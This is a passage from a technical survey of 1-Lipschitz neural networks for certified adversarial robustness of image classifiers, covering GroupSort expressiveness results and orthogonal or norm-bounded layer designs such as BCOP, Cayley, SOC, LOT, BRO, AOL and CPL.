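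| Lee and Chandrakasan | Growing weight decay slowed PGD without stopping it | Removed the benefit of the orthonormality penalty in a small network | Spectral normalisation did far better on SVHN than on CIFAR-10 | No; mostly the same strengths on CIFAR-10 and SVHN |
| Liu and colleagues | From 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³¹ for the product penalty | Raised clean accuracy, lowered robust accuracy | Orthogonality alone helped VGG but not the wide ResNet at 0.01 | Own penalty per network; baselines fixed |
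| Langenberg and colleagues | A stronger rank penalty gave more robustness and less clean accuracy | Not varied | A different small network for each dataset | A few strengths for each network |
| Kanai and colleagues | Strong weight decay prevented training; strong Absum did not | Not varied | Regularisers helped against transferred attacks on CIFAR-10 but not SVHN | Yes, for every method |

Batch normalisation had a large effect wherever researchers varied it. In Lee and Chandrakasan's small network, adding it cut accuracy with the orthonormality penalty under corrected PGD from 5.2% to 0.06%. Liu and colleagues left it out of their main experiments. When they put it back into a wide ResNet, clean accuracy rose to 95.09%, but accuracy under a one-step attack at 0.01 was 34.24%, compared with 47.18% for the version with weight decay and no batch normalisation. Lee and Chandrakasan removed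 batch normalisation from the networks that used spectral normalisation, so some of the apparent benefit of spectral normalisation may come from that removal.

The dataset can matter as much as the regulariser. Under corrected PGD with a budget of 4/255, a 28-layer wide ResNet with spectral normalisation had 2.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 21.97% on SVHN. Weight decay doubled robust accuracy on SVHN, from 3.65% to 7.31%. But on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, weight decay cut the robust accuracy of a 50-layer wide ResNet from 5.30% to 0.64% at a budget of 2/255.

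The best strength also depends on the attack. Kanai and colleagues tried nine strengths of each penalty and five caps on each dataset. For Absum on CIFAR-10, the best strength was 0.1 against single waves and 0.00001 against PGD with adversarial training. The best caps against single waves ranged from 0.1 on SVHN to 10 on MNIST. With adversarial training, the best cap was 10, the loosest tried, on every dataset except SVHN. Adding this cap did no better than adversarial training alone on CIFAR-10 and clearly worse on MNIST.

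## GroupSort networks: what norm-constrained networks can represent

Keeping every layer's norm at or below 1 gives the Lipschitz bound needed for a robustness certificate, but it restricts the functions the network can compute. An ordinary ReLU network under this constraint cannot represent the absolute value |x|, even though |x| is 1-Lipschitz. An activation that sorts its inputs removes this limitation, as does a residual layer with ReLU.

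### The objection of 2018

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) began *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* by considering how much a Lipschitz bound could certify in principle. If there are two classes, and every image in one is more than a distance c from every image in the other, then some function with Lipschitz constant 2/c classifies all of these images correctly under any perturbation shorter than c/2. By their measurements, 95% of CIFAR-10 images lie at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class in ℓ2 distance, which would allow certified radii of 2.29, about 16 times the usual 0.141.

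Huster and colleagues acknowledge that the function in this proof would probably do badly on new images, because it depends on distances to the nearest known ones. But the networks they trained on MNIST, with a penalty on the product of the layer norms, fell far short of the theoretical limit even on the training images. More layers and longer training hardly helped. Huster and colleagues concluded that the networks were underfitting and needed more expressive power.

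A theorem by Huster and colleagues explains part of the shortfall. It concerns ReLU networks, ℓ∞ distance, and the bound k obtained by multiplying the layers' ∞-norms (their largest row sums of absolute weights). The theorem considers the network's output along a straight line through the input space, on which no input value changes faster than the position t. The intrinsic variability of the output's slope is the sum of the sizes of all the changes in slope along the line, plus the size of the slope at each end. Huster and colleagues prove that this total is at most 2k.

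The proof bounds the variability layer by layer. Each input value has a constant slope of at most 1, so its variability is at most 2. A ReLU never increases the variability, and a weighted sum multiplies it by at most the sum of the absolute weights.

The slope of |x| changes by 2, from −1 to 1, and has size 1 at each end, so its variability is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and k must be at least 2. Ten full periods of a sine wave have a variability of about 42, so k must be at least 21. Both functions have a true Lipschitz constant of 1, so certificates based on k would be at most half the correct size for |x| and a twenty-first of the correct size for the sine wave.

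Huster and colleagues extend the result to ℓ2 on the grounds that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its ∞-norm. This is false in general, since the column (1, 1)ᵀ has an ∞-norm of 1 and a spectral norm of √2. The ℓ2 case needs its own argument, which came later the same year.

### The absolute value by hand

Take a network with one input, two hidden units and one output, with weights

W₁ = (1, −1)ᵀ/√2 and W₂ = (1, 1)/√2.

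Both matrices have spectral norm 1. For an input x, the hidden values are x/√2 and −x/√2. ReLU keeps whichever is positive, |x|/√2, and sets the other to zero. The output is |x|/2, which has the right shape but half the slope.

No other weights do better with a single hidden layer. If hidden unit i has incoming weight vᵢ and outgoing weight wᵢ, its ReLU can change the output's slope by at most |wᵢvᵢ|. When the norms of v and w are both at most 1, these changes add up to at most 1. The function s|x| requires a slope change of 2s, so s cannot exceed 1/2.

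If the network sorts the two hidden values in descending order instead of applying ReLU, the sorted values are |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. With the output weights changed to W₂ = (1, −1)/√2, the output is |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|. All the spectral norms are still 1.

The ReLU network loses slope in two places, which we can find by following the gradient backwards. At the output, the gradient with respect to the hidden values is (0.707, 0.707), which has length 1. ReLU sets one of the two components to zero, which leaves a length of 0.707, and W₁ reduces this to 0.5. Sorting only swaps the components or leaves them in place, so the length stays at 1 back to the input.

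### GroupSort and gradient norm preservation

In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) turned this observation into a general activation, GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin or MinMax and turns the values (−1, 3, 2, 0) into (3, −1, 2, 0). With one group for the whole layer, it is called FullSort. Anil and colleagues sort in ascending order, while *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) uses descending order. The order makes no difference because the next layer can reorder the values. Chernodub and Nowicki had proposed the pairwise version in 2016 under another name.

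For small changes in the input, sorting acts as a permutation, which preserves every p-norm of a vector. GroupSort therefore preserves the gradient norm. Anil and colleagues studied networks whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and whose activations act on each value separately, never decrease and are 1-Lipschitz. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh all meet these conditions. They proved that the gradient of such a network's output can have length 1 almost everywhere only if the network is linear.

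The argument starts at the last layer, where the gradient can keep its full length only if every unit that affects the output has an activation slope of exactly 1. Those units pass their values on unchanged, so the last two layers collapse into one linear layer. Repeating this step collapses the whole network into a single linear layer. Since |x| has a slope of magnitude 1 on both sides of zero but is not linear, no such network can equal it. The theorem rules out an exact match but leaves open how closely a deep network could approximate |x|.

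A classifier benefits from having a gradient of length 1 because the largest possible certificate is the distance to the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues point out that this distance, as a function of the input, has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. A 1-Lipschitz score that rises more slowly as the input moves away from the boundary gives a certificate smaller than the true distance.

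Anil and colleagues also proved that if a network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, all the singular values of its weight matrices can be set to 1 without changing the function. They therefore combined GroupSort with orthonormal weight matrices. Spectral normalisation also permits them, but in their experience training with it rarely produced them.

### The universality argument

A network family is universal for 1-Lipschitz functions if it can approximate any of them as closely as desired on a closed and bounded set, without exceeding a Lipschitz constant of 1 itself. The classic universality theorems for neural networks do not help, because their constructions use large weights. Anil and colleagues used a variant of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which requires two things of the family:

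- For any two inputs x and y, and any two target values no further apart than x and y are, some network in the family takes those values at x and y.
- If f and g are in the family, so are their maximum and their minimum. A family with this property is called a lattice.

Let g be the 1-Lipschitz function to approximate, and ε the permitted error. The proof takes three steps:

1. Fix an input x. For every other input y, choose a network that agrees with g at both x and y. Near y, this network stays below g + ε.
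2. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the whole set. The minimum of the corresponding networks agrees with g at x and stays below g + ε everywhere.
3. Build such a minimum for every x. Each one stays above g − ε near its own x, and again finitely many neighbourhoods cover the set. The maximum of the corresponding minima is within ε of g everywhere.

GroupSort networks meet both requirements. A single linear layer can match two values. A GroupSort network can compute the maximum of two networks by running them side by side, applying MaxMin to their outputs and selecting the larger.

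The theorem constrains every weight matrix after the first to an ∞-norm of 1 because the side-by-side construction places the rows of one weight matrix below those of another. This leaves the ∞-norm unchanged but can raise the spectral norm. For example, stacking the 1 × 1 matrix (1) on a copy of itself gives (1, 1)ᵀ, which has spectral norm √2. The constraint on the first matrix depends on how distance between inputs is measured. For ℓ2 distance, each of its rows must have Euclidean length at most 1.

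So the theorem covers functions that are 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, but only for networks whose hidden layers are constrained in the ∞-norm. It does not cover networks with spectral norm constraints throughout, which Anil and colleagues found easier to train. They had not found a Lipschitz function that these networks failed to approximate in practice, but they left open whether the networks can approximate every such function.

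### Experiments with GroupSort

To measure expressive power, Anil and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks to score one set of points high and another low. The largest possible gap between the average scores is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets. They placed one set at the origin and the other on a sphere of radius 1 around it, so the best function is a cone with slope 1 and the largest gap is exactly 1. The table shows the gap each activation achieved.

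| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Maxout | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Maxout keeps only the largest value in each group. The ReLU results are close to the factor of one half found in the hand-worked example, and extra depth helped only a little.

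The choice of weight constraint made a difference on more realistic data. In a similar test, three-layer networks had to separate CIFAR-10 images from the output of an image generator. ReLU networks reached a gap of 1.12 with spectral normalisation and 1.39 with orthonormal weights. MaxMin networks reached 1.62 and 2.08, respectively. Networks that sorted in groups of nine, with orthonormal weights, reached 2.23.

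Anil and colleagues also trained MNIST classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. Around the training images, the singular values of the Jacobian were between 9 and 10 for the GroupSort network and between 4 and 8 for the ReLU network. Under tight constraints, up to about 10% of the ReLU units stayed active across all the training images, so they acted linearly.

For the robustness test, they constrained the ∞-norms and used a loss that penalises margins too small for a chosen ℓ∞ radius. The table gives MNIST accuracy (%) under 200-step PGD.

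| Training | Activation | Clean | PGD, 0.1 | PGD, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 98.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Margin for radius 0.1 | ReLU | 93.8 | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| | MaxMin | 98.1 | 55.6 | 0.2 |
| Margin for radius 0.3 | ReLU | 83.1 | 29.7 | 0.0 |
| | MaxMin | 94.7 | 75.6 | 22.3 |
| Adversarial, 0.15 | ReLU | 98.6 | 84.9 | 0.3 |

MaxMin improved both clean and robust accuracy at each margin setting. Adversarial training was still more robust at a budget of 0.1. Its robust accuracy was low at 0.3 because the fully connected network was small and adversarial training needs more capacity. PGD had difficulty finding adversarial examples for the MaxMin network with the larger margin, so that network's robust accuracy of 22.3% may be too high.

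MaxMin's advantage over ReLU disappears without a strict constraint. In an ordinary wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 94.57% with MaxMin and 95.29% with ReLU, and ReLU was also more accurate with Parseval training.

### Residual networks with ReLU

The limits on ReLU apply to plain chains of layers. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, studied residual layers of the form

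x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. (The CPL and SLL layers in the next section are practical relatives.) With one input, W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer computes x − 2 · ReLU(x), which is −|x|. With W = (−1, 1)/√2 and τ = 2, it sorts two values in descending order, so it can reproduce MaxMin.

Such a layer is always 1-Lipschitz. When two inputs differ by δ, the outputs differ by (I − τWᵀDW)δ, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of I − τWᵀDW lie between −1 and 1, and the outputs are no further apart than the inputs.

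Murari and colleagues prove two universality theorems for single-output networks, with distances measured in the ℓ2 norm. In the first, width and depth can both grow, and the linear map that feeds the input into the first residual layer has no norm limit. The theorem requires only that the network as a whole be 1-Lipschitz, which is hard to enforce. Existing networks of this type limit that map's norm to 1, so the theorem doesn't show that they are universal.

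The second theorem imposes explicit limits on every part and fixes the width at d + 3 for d inputs, or 3,075 for a CIFAR-10 image. Its proof uses the fact that any continuous function made of flat pieces is a maximum of minima of linear functions. The network keeps a copy of the input and computes one linear function at a time. The three extra values hold the results of the comparisons, including the largest minimum found so far. The depth grows with the number of pieces.

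Linear maps between the residual layers recover each new piece from the stored copy. As functions of the whole hidden vector, these maps can have a Euclidean Lipschitz constant above 1. The network is still 1-Lipschitz because the stored copy and each of the three extra values remain 1-Lipschitz functions of the original input. Like the GroupSort theorem, this result does not require a spectral norm limit on every layer.

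### Several outputs, and the question of training

A classifier outputs one score per class. Murari and colleagues show that similar residual networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with several outputs, but the approximating networks may have a Lipschitz constant above 1. They leave a proof for networks with a guaranteed constant of 1 to future work.

The difficulty comes from ℓ2 distance. *Optimising Network Architectures for Provable Adversarial Robustness* (Gouk and Hospedales, 2020) bounds the Lipschitz constant of a set of scores by the p-norm of their individual constants. In ℓ∞, ten 1-Lipschitz scores together are still 1-Lipschitz, and Anil and colleagues extended their theorem to several outputs in that case. In ℓ2, the bound is √10, or about 3.16.

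For certification, however, theorems about single outputs are enough if each class has its own 1-Lipschitz network. A perturbation of length r can lower the leading score by at most r and raise a rival by at most r, so the certified radius is half the margin. Suppose each score is the distance to the edge of its class's region, positive inside and negative outside. An input at distance d from the decision boundary then has a margin of at least 2d and a certified radius of at least d, the largest radius possible. By universality, networks can approximate these scores arbitrarily closely.

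Gouk and Hospedales tested a separate network for each class, training the networks together with ReLU activations and a penalty on the product of the norms. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 4/255 and the strongest penalty, the upper bound on the error was 48.5% for the separate networks, compared with 53.7% for a single network. The ten networks together had roughly 2.5 times as many weights as the single network, but on MNIST separate networks also did better at comparable sizes.

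These theorems do not guarantee that training will find the right weights, and they do not bound the depth a realistic image classifier would need or its accuracy on new images. An expressive activation can still be hard to train. For example, FullSort fitted the cones perfectly, but with orthonormal weights its error on MNIST was 2.06%, compared with 1.25% for MaxMin. The margins a network reaches also depend on the loss.

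### Limits specific to ℓ∞

For ℓ∞ perturbations, replacing ReLU with another activation that acts on each value separately does not help. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves this for networks whose weight matrices have an ∞-norm of at most 1, with any such activations that are 1-Lipschitz. The proof uses inputs with d values, each 0 or 1, so any two different inputs are an ℓ∞ distance of 1 apart and a certified radius of 1/2 is possible for every input. But for any non-constant labelling rule that depends only on how many input values are 1, such as AND, OR or majority, there is a dataset on which these networks cannot certify a radius larger than 1/(2d).

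The OR rule shows why. It assigns the all-zero input to class 0 and the d inputs with a single 1 to class 1. The absolute weights of each first-layer unit sum to at most 1, so changing one input value from 0 to 1 changes the unit by at most 1/d on average over the d possible changes. Later layers take weighted sums with the same limit, and the activations do not enlarge the changes, so each class score also changes by at most 1/d on average. A margin of m on all these inputs requires the difference between the two scores to change by at least 2m for each of the d changes. This difference can change by at most 2/d on average, so m is at most 1/d and the certified radius, m/2, is at most 1/(2d).

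With d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, that is about 0.0006. A sufficiently expressive ℓ2 network could certify an ℓ2 radius of 1/2 on the same data, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 1/56, or about 0.018. The limit may be less severe for real images, because images of two different digits differ in many pixels.

Zhang and colleagues proved a similar limit for approximating the k-th largest of d values, which includes the maximum and the minimum. When the values lie between 0 and 1, the network's error is at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) on some input. A network that always outputs 1/2 has a maximum error of 1/2, so for large d the best possible network is hardly better.

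This result covers the absolute value activation. Under a 2-norm constraint, it is as expressive as MaxMin, because a rotation before and after it turns one into the other. That rotation has an ∞-norm of √2, so the equivalence fails under an ∞-norm constraint.

MaxMin avoids the limit because it compares values with one another, but it may need many layers. Finding the maximum of 784 values takes ten rounds of comparing them in pairs and keeping the larger of each pair. Some other Boolean functions require a depth at least proportional to d, according to Zhang and colleagues.

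*Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) had already introduced a unit that computes the ℓ∞ distance between its input and its weights instead of a weighted sum. By the triangle inequality, the unit is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ for any weights, so training needs no norm constraint. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and every weight is −1, the output is the maximum input plus 1. Zhang and colleagues proved that two layers of these units can represent any Boolean function, or the k-th largest input when the inputs are bounded.

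Their own architecture, SortNet, includes both GroupSort and ℓ∞-distance networks as special cases. The practical version gives geometrically decreasing weights to the sorted values, and a random estimate replaces the sorting during training. They reported better certified robustness than earlier Lipschitz networks on several datasets. On a variant of ImageNet, SortNet also beat the best previous result by any method and cut training time 22-fold.

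## Layers that are orthogonal or 1-Lipschitz by construction

GroupSort networks work best with orthonormal weight matrices, but training with spectral normalisation rarely produces them. Li and colleagues illustrate why with a small example. Suppose a diagonal matrix has entries a and b, neither of which may exceed 1, and is trained to maximise 2a + b. The best choice is a = b = 1, but each gradient step raises a twice as much as b, and dividing the matrix by its larger entry then shrinks both. Training converges to a = 1 and b = 0.5, so the second direction gets only half the gain it is allowed.

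A parameterisation keeps the weight matrix orthogonal throughout training, because its formula maps every value of the free parameters θ to an orthogonal matrix. Ordinary gradient descent on θ therefore works unchanged. After training, most methods can compute the weights once and store them.

### The exponential and the Cayley transform

A matrix A is skew-symmetric if transposing it reverses its sign, so that Aᵀ = −A. For any square matrix θ, the difference θ − θᵀ has this property. The matrix exponential is the series

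exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

When A is skew-symmetric, transposing each term of the power series for exp(A) replaces A with −A. The transpose of exp(A) is therefore exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal.

In two dimensions, A has the rows (0, −t) and (t, 0), where t is the difference between the two off-diagonal entries of θ. Its square is −t²I. The even terms of the series therefore add up to cos t on the diagonal, and the odd terms give ± sin t off it. The result has the rows

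(cos t, −sin t) and (sin t, cos t),

which is a rotation by the angle t. Gradient descent can change t freely, and the matrix stays a rotation.

A program has to truncate the series. At t = 1, the first three terms give a matrix that lengthens every vector by 12%. *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) proves that the error after k terms is at most ‖A‖ᵏ/k!, where ‖A‖ is the spectral norm. Capping the norm at 1.8 keeps the error below 0.000003 with twelve terms, but it also limits the rotation angles to 1.8 radians, or about 103 degrees. A cap of π would allow every matrix that the exponential can produce, because rotating by t is the same as rotating by t − 2π. The exponential cannot produce reflections at any norm.

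The Cayley transform also starts from a skew-symmetric matrix but needs no series:

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

I + A is always invertible, because the eigenvalues of A are imaginary and those of I + A therefore cannot be zero. Q is orthogonal because the factors commute and cancel when it is multiplied by its transpose, (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), leaving the identity. In the 2 × 2 example, Q rotates by 2 · arctan(t) in the opposite direction, so t = 1 gives a quarter-turn.

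A half-turn would require an infinite t. More generally, the transform cannot produce a matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, so it cannot produce reflections either. Multiplying Q by a fixed diagonal matrix of 1s and −1s gives other orthogonal matrices, but gradient descent cannot optimise the signs. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, tried random signs and found no improvement.

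*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* describes an extension to tall matrices. It splits the parameters into a square block U and a remainder V, and uses U − Uᵀ + VᵀV in place of A. The output stacks (I + A)⁻¹(I − A) on top of −2V(I + A)⁻¹. For a column of two numbers, with v as the lower one, this gives

((1 − v²)/(1 + v²), −2v/(1 + v²)),

which has length 1 for every v. With v = 0.5, the column is (0.6, −0.8).

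### The polar factor and the block reflector

The polar factor of θ is θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2). It keeps the singular vectors of θ and sets every singular value to 1. An orthogonal θ does not change, so the formula can produce every orthogonal matrix. It is undefined only if θ has a zero singular value.

The Björck–Bowie iteration from the Parseval section approximates the polar factor. The technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, a comparison of seven layer types, describes a Newton iteration that does the same. It starts with Y = θᵀθ and Z = I, and repeatedly replaces them with ½Y(3I − ZY) and ½(3I − ZY)Z. Z then approaches the inverse square root that the formula needs. (The appendix names Y as the limit, but Y approaches the square root.)

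A faster option uses the Cholesky factorisation θᵀθ = LLᵀ, where L is triangular. The matrix θ(Lᵀ)⁻¹ then has orthonormal columns, although it is usually not the closest such matrix to θ. Standard software solves triangular systems very quickly. In practice, programmers add a small positive number to the diagonal of θᵀθ before factorising, which leaves the singular values slightly below 1, so the bound still holds.

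The block reflector takes a matrix V with n rows and fewer than n columns, and computes

I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The matrix P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the columns of V. Subtracting twice that projection reverses the part of the vector inside this space and leaves the rest unchanged, so the vector keeps its length. The reflector I − 2P is its own inverse, because P² = P gives (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P² = I. With V = (1, 1)ᵀ, for example, it sends (x, y) to (−y, −x).

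This formula is exact without a series or an iteration, and the matrix to invert has only as many rows as V has columns. V must have fewer columns than rows, because any invertible square V gives −I, which leaves nothing to learn. Brau and colleagues, however, list the parameter as a square matrix. A single reflector is symmetric, so it cannot be a 90-degree rotation, but two in succession can.

### BCOP: orthogonal kernels from small pieces

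Applying one of these formulas to the full matrix of a convolution would take far too much computation, and applying it to the reshaped kernel does not make the convolution orthogonal. In 2019, Li and colleagues looked for a practical way to make convolutions orthogonal. Earlier methods gave loose bounds, let singular values vanish, or needed about 50 projections to enforce the Lipschitz constraint tightly.

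Block Convolution Orthogonal Parameterisation (BCOP) builds the kernel from projections. Let P project the list of channel values at a pixel onto some subspace. A kernel of width two with the blocks P and I − P splits each pixel's values into two perpendicular parts, leaves one part in place and moves the other to the neighbouring pixel. If P selects the first of two channels, the layer shifts the second channel by one pixel. The layer preserves the Euclidean norm of its input as long as values that leave the image at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge.

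BCOP builds a 3 × 3 kernel from two vertical and two horizontal pieces of this kind and an orthogonal matrix that mixes the channels. Each projection is RRᵀ, where R has orthonormal columns, so the kernel requires five orthogonalisations. Li and colleagues use 20 Björck–Bowie steps for each.

The rank of a projection is a whole number, so gradient descent cannot move smoothly from one rank to another. For 2 × 2 kernels with n channels, the orthogonal convolutions form at least 2(n + 1)² separate regions, or 8,450 for 64 channels. BCOP fixes every rank at half the number of channels. Li and colleagues proved that a BCOP layer with 2n channels can then represent any convolution of this kind with n channels, though it needs four times as many parameters. BCOP still cannot represent some two-dimensional orthogonal convolutions.

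One training step on CIFAR-10 took 0.138 seconds with BCOP and 0.041 seconds with ordinary convolutions. After training, the kernel is fixed and the layer runs as an ordinary convolution.

Li and colleagues tested expressive power by measuring how far a 1-Lipschitz network with MaxMin activations could separate real images from generated ones. The gap was 9.91 with BCOP and 7.39 with spectral normalisation. It was 8.95 with reshaped kernel orthogonalisation (RKO), which makes the reshaped kernel orthogonal and then divides it by the kernel size.

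### What zero padding does to orthogonality

Most image classifiers surround the image with zeros, but BCOP wraps the image around. Li and colleagues give a short argument for why it has to. Take a one-dimensional kernel with blocks A₋ₖ, …, A₀, …, Aₖ. In the middle of the signal, orthonormal rows require

A₋ₖA₋ₖᵀ + … + AₖAₖᵀ = I.

At the left edge, zero padding removes the blocks with negative indices, and the remaining terms must still add up to I. At the right edge, it removes the blocks with positive indices, and the remaining terms must again add up to I. Adding the two edge conditions and subtracting the middle one gives A₀A₀ᵀ = I. All the other blocks must then be zero, so the kernel has size 1 and cannot mix neighbouring pixels.

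A BCOP layer with zero padding is still 1-Lipschitz, although it loses some signal at the edges. Zero padding is equivalent to placing the image in a larger field of zeros, applying the circular convolution there and cropping the result, none of which can increase a perturbation's norm.

### Cayley layers: one small matrix per frequency

Trockman and Kolter objected that BCOP fixes the kernel size and covers only some of the orthogonal convolutions. Their layer instead makes the small matrix at each frequency of the Fourier transform orthogonal, and with it the whole circular convolution. It works in four steps:

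1. Apply the Fourier transform to the input and the weights.
2. At each frequency, subtract the conjugate transpose of the weight matrix from the matrix itself.
3. Apply the Cayley transform to the difference and multiply the input's values at that frequency by the result.
4. Transform back to pixels.

The layer preserved the length of random inputs to within one part in 100,000. The kernel can be as large as the image without extra computation, and Trockman and Kolter found that widening it from 3 to 5 pixels improved accuracy.

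On a 32 × 32 image with 64 channels, the layer has to invert about 500 matrices of size 64 × 64 at every training step. (There are 1,024 frequencies, but symmetry makes half of them redundant.) Trockman and Kolter found that the layer took between half and four times as long to run as BCOP, depending on the architecture. Inference still needs a forward and an inverse Fourier transform, and the stored matrices take up about 57 times as much memory as a 3 × 3 kernel.

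The layer needs circular padding because a kernel the size of the image has no room for a larger field of zeros. It also cannot skip pixels with a stride of 2, because such a convolution has no inverse. Trockman and Kolter, like Li and colleagues, instead rearrange each 2 × 2 block of pixels into four times as many channels before the convolution.

In the architecture Li and colleagues used, the Cayley layer had a CRA of 59.16% at radius 36/255, against 58.29% for BCOP and 57.50% for RKO. Trockman and Kolter were surprised at how close the methods were. They suggested that exact control over the Lipschitz constant might matter more than orthogonality, which could mainly benefit networks deeper than theirs.

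### SOC: the exponential of a convolution

Singla and Feizi criticised BCOP for training slowly, losing accuracy, and letting errors in its projections carry over into the kernel with no guaranteed bound on their size. Their skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) starts with an arbitrary kernel M. Reversing M in both spatial directions and exchanging its input and output channels transposes the matrix that represents the convolution. Subtracting the result from M gives a kernel L whose matrix is skew-symmetric.

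The layer then applies the exponential to the input X without ever building the large matrix:

X + L⋆X + L⋆L⋆X/2! + …,

where ⋆ stands for convolution. Before that, it scales L down with a proven upper bound on its norm, so that the error formula applies. Twelve terms take eleven convolutions, and with a 3 × 3 kernel they spread each pixel's influence over a 23 × 23 area.

Singla and Feizi report that a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 trains in 54.6% less time with their layer than with BCOP, and that its CRA is 3.91 points higher. For networks with 30 or more layers, they report gains of at least ten points. Their follow-up, *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (2022), further reduced the computation needed for training by computing the gradient for the weights with a single convolution, however many the forward pass uses. At inference, the layer still repeats the convolutions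 for every input.

The original SOC paper states that it assumes zero padding, and its argument holds in that case. For example, with an image of two pixels and the kernel (t, 0, −t), zero padding gives a convolution matrix with rows (0, −t) and (t, 0), whose exponential is the rotation by t from the 2 × 2 example. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) states instead that SOC's proofs assume circular padding while its code uses zeros, and that the effect on the Lipschitz constant is hard to determine.

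This is consistent with the result of Li and colleagues. The SOC layer crops the signal after every convolution, so its weights near the edges differ from those in the middle, and the layer as a whole is not a zero-padded convolution with one fixed kernel. Applying (t, 0, −t) twice to the two pixels multiplies them by −t², whereas first combining the two steps into one kernel gives (t², 0, −2t², 0, t²), which multiplies them by −2t². A layer that precomputes the exponential as a single kernel therefore needs circular padding to stay orthogonal.

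### LOT and BRO

Two later layers also work in the frequency domain, like the Cayley layer, but use different formulas. LOT (2022) uses the polar factor at each frequency, which can have eigenvalues of −1. It computes the inverse square roots with the Newton iteration above, so each training step needs many more matrix multiplications than a Cayley layer does and keeps the intermediate results in memory. At inference, LOT stores about twice as much as a Cayley layer.

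BRO, presented at ICML 2025, uses the block reflector. Unlike LOT, it needs no iteration, so it avoids the error from stopping one early. If V has a quarter as many columns as rows, the matrices to invert are also a quarter of the size in each dimension. The number of columns fixes how many directions the layer reverses at each frequency, and training cannot change that number. Like the other two, BRO assumes circular padding and needs Fourier transforms at inference.

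### AOL: a bound from column overlaps

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, gave up exact orthogonality. They claim that their almost-orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layer was the first to combine a formal guarantee with efficiency and ease of use, for any linear layer and any training objective. For a dense matrix θ, it uses the weights

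W = θD^(−1/2),

where D is a diagonal matrix. With G = θᵀθ, which holds the inner products between the columns of θ, each diagonal entry is a sum of absolute values along a row:

Dᵢ = |Gᵢ₁| + |Gᵢ₂| + … + |Gᵢₙ|.

To prove that W is 1-Lipschitz, take any input x and let y = D^(−1/2)x. Then

‖Wx‖² = yᵀGy = Σᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼyᵢyⱼ ≤ Σᵢⱼ |Gᵢⱼ| · (yᵢ² + yⱼ²)/2,

because a product yᵢyⱼ is never larger in absolute value than the average of the two squares. G is symmetric, so both halves of the last sum are equal, and together they give

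Σᵢ yᵢ² · Σⱼ |Gᵢⱼ| = Σᵢ Dᵢyᵢ² = Σᵢ xᵢ² = ‖x‖².

So W never lengthens an input, whatever θ is. (A column of zeros needs separate treatment, since its Dᵢ is zero.)

If two columns of length 1 are at an angle of 60 degrees, their inner product is 0.5, so both diagonal entries of D are 1.5 and the rescaling shrinks both columns to a length of 0.82. The singular values of W are then 1 and 0.58, so W shrinks inputs along one direction to 0.58 of their length. If the columns were perpendicular, D would be the identity and both singular values would be 1.

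Prach and Lampert report that the learned matrices end up close to orthogonal, and the formula suggests why. The squared singular values of W add up to

G₁₁/D₁ + G₂₂/D₂ + … + Gₙₙ/Dₙ.

Each fraction is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if that column is perpendicular to all the others. Any overlap therefore reduces how much the layer passes on in total. Large margins under a fixed Lipschitz bound require the network to preserve as much of the signal as possible, so the classification loss favours perpendicular columns, whereas in the Parseval method it could work against them. Enlarging θ does not reduce the loss, since it leaves W unchanged. The loss favours orthogonality less strongly when the network can reach the required margins with less of the signal, and the columns cannot all be perpendicular if W has more columns than rows.

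For a convolution, AOL convolves the kernel with itself, as Wang and colleagues' penalty does, and sums the absolute values over channels and shifts. The amount of computation does not depend on image size or batch size, and the bound also holds with zero padding.

### Residual layers: CPL, SLL and Sandwich

Orthogonal layers fit badly into residual networks. According to Li and colleagues, a 1-Lipschitz block that adds its input to its output can preserve gradient norms only if it does nothing but add a constant. The convex potential layer (CPL), from *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), subtracts instead:

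x − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀReLU(θx + b).

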